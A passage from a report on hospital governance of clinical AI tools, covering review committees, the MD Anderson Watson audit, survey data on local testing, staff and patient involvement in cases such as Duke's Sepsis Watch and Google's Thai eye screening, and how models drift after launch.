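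In a full review, specialists in clinical care, IT, law, privacy and ethics assess the tool's accuracy, safety and bias, and how it would fit into daily work. They may test it on the hospital's own data or ask for a pilot and then review it again. The committee makes the final decision at some health systems, while at others senior executives or the manager whose budget pays for the tool decide. Where the committee only advises, executives can adopt a tool it recommended against, and the committee may then have to find ways to reduce the risks.

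Once a tool is in use, some hospital systems require a named person to monitor it, while others have the committee audit tools on a schedule. Either way, somebody also needs the authority to switch the tool off. A nurse manager who notices that a score has become inaccurate but can't switch the tool off has to persuade someone else to do it while the tool keeps running.

### How MD Anderson's Watson project bypassed its controls

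The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center had many of these controls, as ordinary IT and purchasing rules, before AI committees were common. In 2012 it began building the Oncology Expert Advisor with IBM, using the company's Watson technology. The software was supposed to combine patients' records with the medical literature, recommend treatments and match patients to clinical trials. MD Anderson hoped it would help cancer doctors elsewhere give the same standard of care as its own specialists.

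The MD Anderson project is easily confused with Watson for Oncology, a commercial product that IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. IBM said the two were separate, according to Best Practice AI. An official audit covered the MD Anderson project, while the reports of unsafe recommendations concern Watson for Oncology.

#### What the audit found

The University of Texas System published its audit in January 2017. MD Anderson had spent $62.1 million on its IBM Watson project, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). About $39 million went to IBM and nearly $23 million to the consultancy PwC, which was supposed to write a business plan. MD Anderson extended the IBM contract 12 times, according to CIO, a technology magazine. The project began with one group of blood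 disorders and later added five more types of leukaemia, then lung cancer.

The auditors found problems with almost every check on the spending. MD Anderson awarded six of the seven service agreements without competitive bidding and set fees "just below the amount that would have required Board approval", according to the audit, quoted by Fierce Biotech. The IT department never formally approved the project. The auditors examined ten invoices and found evidence of proper review and approval for only two, according to The Medical Republic's *When it comes to medical care, the dreams of artificial intelligence*. Staff remembered verbal approval for another four but had no record of it. Ars Technica reported that the centre had also spent donations it had not yet received, leaving the project with a deficit of $11.59 million.

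In 2016 MD Anderson moved to Epic's health-record system, and nobody updated the advisor to work with it. IBM ended support for the advisor that September. By then it was not in clinical use, and no other hospital had piloted it. The agreement with IBM prohibited using the advisor to treat patients.

Lynda Chin, who led the project until 2015, disputed much of this. In Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, she said the project was a research experiment and shouldn't have had to follow the rules for IT projects. She said the contractors had delivered what they owed, though not exactly what the original contracts specified. She also said the chief information officer and other IT leaders attended weekly meetings and could have objected.

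Her last point has some merit, because the IT leaders knew about the project and apparently let it continue. But attending a meeting is not the same as a formal review, which would have required them to approve the project or object on the record. Independent approval was especially important because Chin was married to the centre's president. On the deliverables, the university's chancellor accepted that research goals change, but said the records were too incomplete to tell whether the contractors had met the revised goals.

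The audit covered contracts and purchasing, and the auditors explicitly offered no opinion on the science or on what the system could do, so it is not evidence that the software gave bad advice. Cancer specialists at MD Anderson told the auditors that the system was close to 90% accurate in internal tests on lung cancer, but needed significant updating before further testing. IBM said that MD Anderson could probably have put it into use.

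#### What the press reported about Watson for Oncology

IBM said in 2018 that 230 hospitals worldwide used Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for 13 cancers. The main criticisms came from the health news site STAT. Its 2017 investigation, republished by KQED, reported that the software depended on about two dozen Sloan Kettering doctors, who entered their own recommendations.

Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) summarises a July 2018 STAT report on slides that Andrew Norden, a senior IBM Watson Health doctor, had presented inside the company a year earlier. The slides included customers' complaints about inaccurate recommendations, and some recommendations conflicted with national treatment guidelines. In one example, a 65-year-old man had lung cancer and severe bleeding, and the software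 recommended a treatment that included a drug with a prominent warning against use in patients with serious bleeding. A doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida told IBM that the hospital had bought the product for marketing, and in the hope that it would improve, but could not use it for most cases.

According to the documents, the fault lay in how IBM and Sloan Kettering had trained the software. Engineers had made up patient cases, and one or two doctors had taught the system which treatments to recommend for them. This probably means one or two doctors for each type of cancer, which would roughly match the couple of dozen in the earlier investigation. Software trained this way learns which treatments those doctors prefer, but it doesn't learn whether a treatment worked, because the patients aren't real.

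Sloan Kettering replied that it had first used real patients' data, and that IBM later decided invented cases would work better because cancer treatment changes quickly and old records would teach the software outdated care. That is a good reason not to rely on old records alone, but it doesn't justify relying on so few doctors, all from one specialist hospital. Sloan Kettering also said it believed the unsafe recommendations arose in testing, not in the care of actual patients. Morris (2018) reported that no patients were harmed. IBM said it had released 11 updates in the previous year, some of which added national guidelines.

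These reports are weaker evidence than the audit because they rest on leaked documents, IBM called the account inaccurate and out of date, and the published summaries omit how often the software made unsafe recommendations. They are still a good reason for hospitals to test such a product on their own cases.

### Relying on the vendor's evidence

Hospitals may not be able to rely on what vendors tell them. IBM executives repeatedly told customers that Watson's advice was based on real patient data, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. The slides also indicated that IBM had designed studies to produce favourable results. If those reports are right, a hospital committee could have asked how IBM trained the software, read the published studies, and still approved it based on false information.

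Hospitals need staff to check AI tools for themselves, but some of the health systems Parker and colleagues spoke to had governance teams of only one to three people. These teams sometimes concentrated on the developer's performance figures, along with privacy, legal and IT questions. They judged how well a tool worked locally through informal pilots or after launch, when staff were already using it. A team working this way could easily have accepted Epic's figures for its first sepsis model.

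### How many hospitals test their tools

The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey of US hospitals' information technology. In 2024 the association invited every hospital's chief executive to respond, but the person who knew most about the hospital's technology usually did so. About 2,250 general hospitals (51%) responded. Of these, 1,587 used predictive AI and answered questions about whether anyone had evaluated their models on the hospital's or health system's own data.

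| Type of evaluation | At least a few models | All or most models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

After launch, 79% of hospitals monitored at least some of their models, and 58% monitored all or most of them. Some reviews misreport the 58% as the share that did any monitoring.

Few hospitals said they did no evaluation, about 3% for accuracy, 5% for bias and 3% for monitoring, based on subtracting the first and last columns from 100%. Most of the hospitals that didn't report an evaluation didn't know whether one had been done. That is worrying, because the respondent should have been the person best placed to know. Some of those hospitals may have tested their models in a department that the respondent did not deal with, but in that case nobody had a full picture of which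 tools were safe to use.

The true figures could be lower, because hospitals with poor oversight may have been less willing to answer. The researchers weighted the answers for differences in size, ownership and region between hospitals that replied and those that didn't, but this cannot fully correct the bias. The survey also didn't ask how good the tests were, so a hospital that compared a few dozen predictions with outcomes could give the same answer as one that ran a study as thorough as Michigan's.

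Some sources still cite lower figures, with 61% of hospitals evaluating their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) dates these figures to 2023 but does not define them. They almost certainly count hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models, since the survey's 2023 figures for that group were 63% and 44%. Including hospitals that evaluated only some or a few models raises the 2023 figures to 80% and 73%. The share of hospitals that evaluated any models therefore barely changed by 2024, while the share that evaluated all or most of them rose.

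#### The gap between rich and poor hospitals

Testing is much less common at hospitals with fewer resources. The following figures are for hospitals that evaluated all or most of their predictive models in 2024.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Uses the leading record supplier | 80% | 64% | 63% |
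| Uses another record supplier | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Independent hospitals were also less likely to use predictive AI, at 37% compared with 86% of hospitals in larger systems. Those that do use it have a harder time than wealthy teaching hospitals making sure it suits their patients. McDill quotes Paige Nong, who led the 2023 study, as saying that hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf" that may suit a very different population. Local testing therefore matters most at the hospitals with the least money and staff to do it.

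Small hospitals also have fewer patients to test a model on. A hospital with 25 beds, all full, and an average stay of four days would have about 2,300 stays a year. If 2% of those stays involved sepsis, there would be only 46 cases. That might be enough to notice that a model misses most of them, but too few to show much about whether it works equally well for different groups of patients. Small hospitals could pool their data or rely on tests at similar hospitals nearby, though someone would still have to organise and pay for this.

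Published guidance is relatively cheap to share. Fierce Healthcare's *Coalition for Health AI unveils governance playbooks for responsible AI adoption* describes one set of templates, which hospitals can also use to prepare for a planned voluntary certification. But hospitals still need analysts, and Parker and colleagues heard from health systems that worried they could not afford to hire or train one.

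### When everyone is responsible

In the 2024 survey, 66% of hospitals using predictive AI had a committee or task force specifically for it. Yet 74% named more than one body as accountable for evaluating models, and 38% named four or five. Hospitals commonly named department heads, general decision-support committees, senior executives and IT staff.

Sharing the work can be sensible, because a privacy officer and an intensive care doctor will notice different problems. But each may assume another has checked the tool's accuracy, or all of them may be able to raise concerns while none can stop the tool. The survey had no question about who had the final say, so it can't show how many hospitals have this problem. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls the wider pattern an "accountability vacuum", in which nobody has clearly assigned the duties or nobody carries them out.

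In *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed a large hospital in Hebei Province, China, for 18 months as it introduced AI to sort patients before consultations, support cancer team meetings and monitor drug treatment. The hospital temporarily suspended one of these uses because it was unclear who had authority over updates. Tian and colleagues argue that hospitals often discover such gaps only by using a tool, and so can't settle every responsibility in advance. That seems right for some details, but any hospital can foresee that software will need updating and can decide before launch who will approve the changes.

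Some health systems have responded by appointing a chief AI officer, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*. This gives staff one person to go to, but it helps only if that person can overrule a department that wants to keep a faulty tool.

### Tools that nobody approved

Staff can also use AI that the committee has never seen. A doctor can paste a patient's history into a public chatbot without a contract, a budget or new software, so a committee that finds out about tools through the purchasing department won't hear about it. Nobody at the hospital will have measured how accurate the chatbot is for that task, and if someone finds a dangerous fault, the hospital won't know whom to warn. The doctor may also have sent the patient's data to a company that has no agreement with the hospital.

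Staff sometimes don't know that they are using an unreviewed tool. Parker and colleagues found that health systems had trouble noticing when a vendor added AI to a product they already owned, or significantly changed an AI tool they had already approved. A contract that requires the vendor to announce such changes would help if someone at the hospital reads the announcements and can delay the update.

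The national survey can't show how common unapproved use is, because it covers predictive models that staff see through the health-record system and leaves out public chatbots. The executives who fill it in may also not know what staff do on their own phones. A hospital would learn more by asking staff anonymously whether they use chatbots and what for. If many of them want help summarising long records, banning chatbots without offering an approved alternative will probably just make the practice harder to detect.

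### Whether committees and frameworks improve care

Hospitals that want better oversight can draw on plenty of published advice. Alami and colleagues reviewed 19 frameworks for governing AI in health systems and scored them from 1 to 7 on several aspects of quality. Fourteen scored 3 or lower for the methods used to develop them, and 17 scored 3 or lower for implementability, which covers matters such as costs, obstacles and whether a hospital could keep the arrangements going. The review rated the paper by Parker and colleagues, among others, as low quality overall.

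The ratings depend heavily on how fully a document explains itself, so a low score doesn't mean the advice is wrong. But some gaps would matter to a hospital trying to follow the advice. Fourteen frameworks recommended starting a project by identifying the need or problem, but none offered a tool or guidelines for doing so. They also divided responsibilities in such different and overlapping ways that Alami and colleagues could not fully summarize who should do what.

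There is even less evidence on whether following a framework makes care safer. *Governance for safe and responsible AI in healthcare organisations* reviewed 77 frameworks found through a search last updated in March 2025. Only 15 included an oversight mechanism such as a committee, and nobody had evaluated any of the frameworks for effectiveness.

*From Principles to Practice*, published in *BMJ Digital Health & AI* in September 2026, presents a newer framework that is meant to be more practical. It provides a checklist for reviewing tools and adjusts the level of oversight to how digitally advanced the organisation is. The researchers tested it in workshops and on example tools, and reported that the checklist was usable and helped to identify risks. These tests don't establish that hospitals using the checklist choose better tools or that their patients have better outcomes.

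Researchers could test whether review committees help by introducing the same review process at similar hospitals at different times. They could then record how many faulty tools each hospital rejected or withdrew, how long approvals took and what happened to patients. This would be fairer than comparing hospitals that have committees with those that don't, because the richer hospitals that can afford a committee may give better care anyway.

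So far, the case for committees is indirect. Local testing has repeatedly found serious problems that were missing from vendors' figures, and a committee with enough authority can require such testing. This is a good reason to have someone who can demand a test and act on the result, but a much weaker reason to adopt any particular committee structure or a long approval form.

#### The cost of reviewing too much

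Review can also harm patients by delaying a tool that works. CHARTwatch ran silently at St. Michael's for about nine months before staff saw any alerts. If the system caused the later fall in unexpected deaths, an earlier launch might have saved some of the patients who died in those months. But the developers also used the silent trial to deal with problems in the live data, and an earlier launch would have sent staff alerts before that work was finished.

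Parker and colleagues found that governance took a lot of resources at every health system they studied, and that tools often went through several rounds of review. A small hospital that copied the whole process might approve very little. Slow review may also encourage people to bypass it, especially if they believe, as Chin did, that the usual rules don't suit an innovative project.

Weak oversight can also cause delays. Tian and colleagues describe a "pilot trap", in which promising tools never get beyond a trial. They blame much of this on unclear ownership and on projects that depend on temporary funding or one enthusiastic staff member. In such cases, naming an owner early could get a useful tool to patients sooner.

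There is little data on how long reviews take or how many patients miss out as a result, so it is hard to say how much review is too much. A committee can still avoid some unnecessary delay by quickly clearing tools that pose little risk. For riskier tools, it could set an end date and a passing standard before a silent trial begins, and extend the trial only to resolve a specific problem.

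## Leaving out clinicians, nurses and patients

An AI committee needs to hear from a tool's stakeholders to learn what happens on the ward when an alert goes off, because checking the tool's accuracy doesn't show this. Stakeholders are the people who use the tool or are affected by it, including clinicians, nurses, patients, carers and managers.

Clinicians know which decision a tool is supposed to help with. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed emergency doctors at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina about the hospital's sepsis alerts. One said that an hour after every order for blood cultures, a nurse would phone to say the patient had triggered the alert. The doctor learned nothing new from the call. Epic's first sepsis model had the same weakness.

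Nurses know how much work an alert creates and who does it. They also know about practical problems, such as a dark examination room, that don't appear in the data. A care-management nurse might have warned the developers of the cost-predicting algorithm that patients who cost little can still be very sick.

Patients know how a referral burdens them, what they thought they had agreed to, and what worries them. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 studies of people's views. In one, Canadian patient and family advisers worried about losing human contact but hoped AI would shorten the wait for a scan. In another, Australian women broadly accepted AI in breast screening as long as it performed well and people stayed involved.

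### Informing, consulting and sharing decisions

Hospitals can involve people in very different ways. A hospital about to switch on a sepsis alert could inform the nurses by emailing them the start date. It could consult them by asking how many alerts they can handle, then set the threshold itself. Or it could share the decision by giving nurses votes on the committee that sets the threshold and can postpone the launch.

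The American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein drew similar distinctions in a 1969 article on citizens' participation in government. She counted informing and consulting as tokenism when people have no power to make anyone act on their views. That seems too harsh for hospitals, where a manager who listens can fix a lot without holding a vote, but her distinction is still useful for reading announcements. Diaz (2026), in *The new voice in health system AI decisions*, reported that workers at Kaiser, HCA and Mayo Clinic shape AI investments and the design of tools, but "shape" could mean anything from making suggestions to having a veto.

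The right level of involvement depends on the decision. Many patients will want a say in whether software records their conversation with a doctor, but few will want one in how a model handles missing blood results.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so patients need regular eye checks. Thailand's health ministry aimed to screen 60% of the country's diabetic patients each year. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand had about 4.5 million of these patients and only 200 retinal specialists, or one for every 22,500.

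*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines how nurses at 11 clinics used a Google deep-learning system that reads photographs of patients' eyes. Before the system was introduced, nurses sent the photographs to a specialist elsewhere, and the whole process could take up to ten weeks. The system could read an image in under ten minutes, with an accuracy of more than 90%. The researchers visited regularly over eight months to observe and interview the nurses, while a separate study measured the system's accuracy.

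The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to refuse any image below a certain standard, which was sensible because a blur or a dark patch can hide signs of disease. But the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Under the study's original rules, every patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day.

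That was hard for patients who had no car or would lose a day's pay. Nurses were frustrated because they thought some of the rejected images showed healthy eyes, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing them. The system also had to upload each image over the internet, which was slow at several clinics. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and staff could screen only ten in the first two hours.

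NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reported that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because an immediate referral could mean hardship. Anyone reviewing only the images would have missed this, because those patients had none taken for the study.

Beede and colleagues found that the nurses also saw benefits in the system. The nurses hoped to learn from its readings and to use them as backup when doctors dismissed their own ("They don't believe us," one nurse said).

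Google changed the rules during the study. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explained that eye specialists began reviewing rejected images alongside patients' records, so patients travelled only if a specialist thought it necessary. Agyei cites the Thai clinics as an example of unclear accountability in clinical AI. In one respect they are a better example than most, because the researchers were there to see the problem and had the authority to fix it before a wider launch. Still, the researchers could have found the dim rooms and slow connections sooner by spending a few days in the clinics before writing the referral rule.

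Even so, the system's accuracy compared well with that of specialists. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a test on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked the same images, and its specificity was about the same as theirs. The study referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure includes referrals for poor vision and unreadable images as well as signs of disease, so it doesn't show how many people made an unnecessary trip.

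Unnecessary referrals will matter more as screening grows. *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy* (Wang, 2025) announced a plan to support about a million screenings in poorer Thai communities over ten years, at no out-of-pocket cost to patients. If an image-quality rule led to a needless referral in one screening out of 50, patients would make about 20,000 wasted trips.

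### Duke's Sepsis Watch

Duke involved its staff much earlier. In October 2015 a group of frontline clinicians proposed a project to detect sepsis sooner, and the hospital launched the result, Sepsis Watch, three years later. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how doctors and nurses worked with data scientists, statisticians and IT leaders, and discussed what they needed before anyone wrote code.

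The most important decision was probably who should get the alerts. Duke's earlier automatic warnings had worn staff out without improving patients' outcomes, so the team sent the new ones to rapid response nurses, who help with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. One of these nurses monitors everyone in the emergency department on a tablet. When the software flags a patient as septic or at high risk, the nurse reads the patient's record and phones the emergency doctor. The patient goes on the treatment list only after the doctor agrees.

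Nurses changed the software as well as the procedure around it. The developers had imagined a screen showing risk scores, but after repeated meetings with the nurses they built a tool for tracking each patient's care. In the second version, they removed a "snooze" setting that hid a patient for 12 hours, so that every patient stayed visible. The team also agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour, and took that into account when setting the threshold.

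Some problems appeared only after launch. Nurses were first told to phone the charge nurse at emergency intake, who was supposed to pass the message on. The team found that messages needed to go straight to the bedside nurse, and changed the procedure.

#### The work of making alerts acceptable

The rapid response nurses had rarely dealt with emergency doctors before, and now they were phoning to suggest that a doctor might have missed something. Some doctors asked who the nurses were. Others worried that a patient could sue if they ignored a warning that turned out to be right.

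Sandhu and colleagues found that the nurses worked out their own ways of handling this. They grouped several patients into one call and avoided phoning just before a shift change. Some asked whether it was a good time to talk, and others mentioned a detail from the patient's record to show that they had read it.

Nurses also had to answer doctors' questions about a model they couldn't explain. In WIRED's *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, the nurse Dina Sarro recalled doctors asking why the software had flagged a patient. "I wouldn’t have a good answer because it’s based on an algorithm," she said. Sarro is a co-author of Duke's own account of the project.

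Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, use "repair work" to mean restoring the working relationships that a new tool disrupts. They argue that this work is often hidden and undervalued, though the tool is no use until somebody does it. A hospital that buys the software but gives nobody time for the phone calls would have only part of what Duke used, because the calls are part of the repair work.

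Doctors found the calls more noticeable than pop-up alerts, but also disruptive. Nurses sometimes did not feel confident enough to call until more information appeared in a patient's record, and the delay shortened the early warning.

Doctors also trusted the model less than nurses did. Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors, and three of the nurses but only one of the doctors had helped to develop the programme. Involvement may explain the difference in trust, but the two groups might have disagreed anyway, because the programme gave nurses a role that many of them enjoyed and interrupted doctors' work.

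Sendak and colleagues list no patients on the design team for Duke's Sepsis Watch. They also say the team never used the term "artificial intelligence" when presenting it, and called it a tool to support doctors and nurses. Duke gave staff figures on the model's performance, so it wasn't keeping the model secret, but avoiding the term may have made it harder for staff to ask the questions they would have asked about AI.

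#### What the 2025 validation can show

Sepsis Watch later performed well at Summa Health, a community health system. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the model on 205,005 patient encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four Summa emergency departments and found AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.960. Several of the researchers had helped to develop the model, so an independent test would be useful.

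The model's area under the precision-recall curve, roughly its average positive predictive value across levels of sensitivity, was only 0.18 to 0.25, so nurses at Summa could still face many false alarms.

Duke's data and statistical methods could explain the model's good performance at Summa just as well as staff involvement at Duke, so the performance doesn't prove that involving staff made the model accurate. If anything, it suggests that the model can be accurate without its users helping to design it, because Summa's staff were not on the Duke team that designed it. As with Epic's first sepsis model, part of the accuracy may also come from clinicians' own suspicions of sepsis, since the model's inputs include antibiotics and lactate tests.

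Involving staff is more likely to affect whether anyone acts on an alert. Neither the validation nor Duke's 2020 account measured that, and the 2020 account reported no results for patients. Before the launch, only 51% of patients with sepsis in Duke's emergency department got their antibiotics, lactate test and blood culture within three hours. Duke planned to compare care before and after the launch, but that comparison couldn't separate the effect of involving staff from the effects of the model, the training and the nurses' phone calls.

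### Patients' records and patients' consent

Developers can listen carefully to clinicians and still leave patients out. In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals, began giving DeepMind, Google's AI company, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was building Streams, a phone app that alerts clinicians to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Streams used a standard NHS formula and no machine learning, but the resulting dispute was about patient data and would have been much the same if the app had used AI.

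In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act. The trust had let DeepMind use the records to test the app's safety without properly telling patients. It had relied on implied consent, the principle that patients who accept treatment also accept that the people treating them will see their records. That principle easily covers a laboratory that analyses a patient's blood, but it is much harder to apply to a technology company testing an unfinished app on the records of people who mostly had no kidney injury.

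The regulator required the trust to establish a legal basis for any future tests, assess the effect on privacy and commission an audit. It didn't fine the trust or make it stop using Streams. DeepMind admitted that it had concentrated on what doctors and nurses wanted, and had not considered that patients should help shape its work.

A former patient later sued Google and DeepMind for compensation on behalf of everyone whose records the trust had shared. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in December 2024. The claim could rely only on circumstances common to every member of the group, and the court was not satisfied that every member could reasonably have expected the information the trust passed on to stay private. The regulator's finding that the trust broke the law still stands, but such a finding doesn't guarantee patients compensation.

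#### AI that records consultations

Software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes raises the question of consent more directly, because the patient is in the room and the doctor can ask. US federal law and most states allow a recording if one person in the conversation agrees, and that person can be the doctor. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation and lets people sue for $5,000 per violation.

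In November 2025 a patient filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a hospital system in San Diego, over its use of recording software from Abridge. The patient alleged that Sharp had recorded an appointment without consent. The complaint also alleged that the visit notes said the patient had been told about the recording and had agreed to it, and that neither was true.

Whatever the outcome of the case, hospitals can check for false consent statements like the one alleged. If software or a template adds a sentence about consent to every note, an auditor can't tell from the notes which patients actually agreed. The hospital would learn more by asking a sample of patients what their doctor told them. It could also count refusals, since a clinic that records thousands of visits without a refusal may not be giving people a real choice.

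Consent also gives patients only limited involvement. A patient who agrees to a recording is deciding only about that visit. She has no say in which company the hospital chose or how long the audio is kept, and she may not know enough to ask.

### What surveys of staff and patients have found

National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the US, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses and union members in early 2024. Sixty per cent disagreed that they trusted their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. The union campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, and nurses who share its worries may have been more likely to answer, so the figure for all nurses could be quite different.

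The evidence on patients comes from a better sample. Paige Nong and Jodyn Platt surveyed 2,039 adults across the US in 2023 for *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025. They found that 66% had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 58% had low trust that it would make sure an AI tool didn't harm them. Many people have used chatbots for health questions since then, and their views may have changed.

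Most of the evidence on clinical leaders is press reporting. Dyrda (2026), in *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren’t sold*, reported that chief medical, nursing and medical information officers at major health systems thought spending on AI was outpacing strategic discipline. Their comments show that some senior clinicians are uneasy, but not how many.

Surveys like these are a poor substitute for involvement. If a hospital learns that most patients distrust its AI, it still doesn't know which tool worries them or what would reassure them.

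### Whether involvement improves results

To find out whether involvement helps, researchers would need to introduce the same tool in two ways. Some hospitals would let nurses and patients help decide how it worked, while others would use the vendor's standard set-up. They could then compare how often staff acted on correct alerts, how much time staff spent on false ones, and how patients fared. None of the studies of clinical AI described here made this comparison.

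Reviews haven't filled the gap. The 44 studies that Kuo and colleagues gathered mainly record people's views, many of them about hypothetical tools. Patients, researchers and healthcare leaders were under-represented. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) reviewed prediction models in actual use, but the studies differed too much in design and in what they measured to be pooled meaningfully.

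Some indirect evidence suggests that nurses' cooperation matters. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) studied another sepsis alert in two emergency departments. In-hospital deaths from sepsis were 1.9 percentage points lower after the alert was introduced. Nurses reported passing on their concern to a doctor or other provider in about 55% of cases, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. That fits the idea that an alert helps only if someone acts on it. But nurses may have been quicker to report patients who looked sicker, whom doctors would have treated sooner anyway. Other changes in care may also have contributed to the lower death rate, because the study compared periods before and after the launch. The study also did not test whether involving nurses in the alert's design made a difference.

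Outside AI, a 2018 review in *The BMJ* by Joanna Crocker and colleagues pooled comparative studies of clinical trials and found that involving patients and the public raised the odds of people enrolling by about 16%. The range of plausible effects extended close to zero. The result suggests that patients can spot an off-putting leaflet or an inconvenient appointment, and they could probably spot similar problems in a consent form about AI, but better recruitment is very little evidence of whether they would make a sepsis alert safer.

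The case for involvement therefore rests mostly on examples like the Thai clinics, where nurses revealed problems that did not show up in accuracy figures. These examples are good evidence that staff know useful things, but weaker evidence for any particular way of involving them, partly because hospitals have little reason to publish consultations that changed nothing.

Hospitals also have a reason to involve patients that doesn't depend on results. The people whose records the Royal Free shared had an interest in knowing about it even if Streams worked perfectly. A hospital can therefore justify asking patients without a trial showing that this improves their health, though it would need evidence before claiming that it does.

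### When involvement is token or slow

Much involvement is arguably for show. A hospital can invite two patients to a committee after it has signed the contract and still call the tool "co-designed". The people who take part may also be unrepresentative. Just over half of the 50 women in the Australian study of breast screening had been to university. The same can be true of clinicians. The two dozen specialists who trained Watson for Oncology all came from one hospital.

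Hospitals can guard against leaving out clinicians, nurses and patients by involving them while plans can still change, and by recording what changed as a result. At Duke, those changes included removing the snooze setting and adding the rule about whom to phone. Kuo and colleagues recruited five patient and public contributors for their review, met them monthly and collected their written comments every week. This gave the contributors more than one chance to object, though it doesn't prove that their involvement improved the review.

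The other objection is the time required. Duke estimated that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, roughly what four full-time employees work in a year, not counting students and trainees. A pilot planned for 12 months took several years. Few small hospitals could spare that much staff time, and patients may go without a useful tool while the work continues.

But the estimate covers the whole project, including building a new model and connecting it to the hospital's records, so most of those hours may not have gone to involvement. Listening to users can take much less time. The 15 interviews by Sandhu and colleagues lasted 35 minutes on average, or less than nine hours in total, though analysing them took longer. Duke stopped requiring nurses to phone doctors who had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment, partly because of what it learned from the interviews.

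Failing to consult patients can also waste money. Bruce (2026) reported in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* that health systems were dropping AI tools that patients had ignored. Asking patients first might have prevented some of those purchases, although people cannot always predict what they will use.

A hospital short of time can also involve staff and patients while it does other work. During a silent trial, for example, it could wait until patients had gone home and then ask nurses what they would have done about a sample of the hidden alerts. That would add little or no delay, and the hospital could still change the threshold or the procedure before the first live alert.

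## What happens when nobody monitors a tool after launch

A tool can pass its tests, work well at launch and then get worse even though its software has not changed. The model applies fixed rules to new data, so it stays accurate only while those data mean what they did during training.

### How a score drifts

Suppose a model adds points for a history of heart failure, which it identifies by diagnosis codes beginning with 428. In October 2015, US hospitals switched to a new edition of the codes, in which heart failure begins with I50. Unless someone updates the model, it will miss heart failure in the new records and score those patients as if they didn't have it. New equipment can cause similar errors, as the new troponin test at St. Michael's might have done if the developers had missed it.

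A change in treatment is hard to spot because the data still look normal, but their meaning has changed. If doctors once gave high-flow oxygen only to patients on their way to intensive care, a model trained on data from those years will treat it as a sign of danger. When the ward starts giving it to moderately ill patients, their risk scores will rise even though they are no sicker. The mix of patients can also change, as when a hospital opens a cancer unit and admits more people whose abnormal blood counts come from chemotherapy. A sepsis model may treat those counts as signs of infection.

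The first months of COVID-19 changed both hospitals' patients and their practices. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, counted the alerts from version 1 of Epic's sepsis model. Daily alerts rose by 43%, although nobody had altered the software and the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan's hospital turned the alerts off in April 2020. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, leaving sicker patients, and severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis, but staff still had more alerts to answer.

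Drift can also make a tool miss patients it should flag. The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses an algorithm to predict which cancer patients are likely to die soon, so that doctors remember to ask about their wishes. KFF Health News reported in 2025 that the algorithm had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the study that found the problem, said the algorithm had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. His team suspected that patients were having fewer laboratory tests, which gave the algorithm less data. Its overall AUROC barely changed. This can happen when every patient's score drops by a similar amount, because the ranking of patients stays much the same but fewer of them reach the threshold.

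*Healthcare AI governance needs post launch control* points out that vendor updates can also change a tool, so the version running months later may not be the one the hospital reviewed.

### When a useful warning looks wrong

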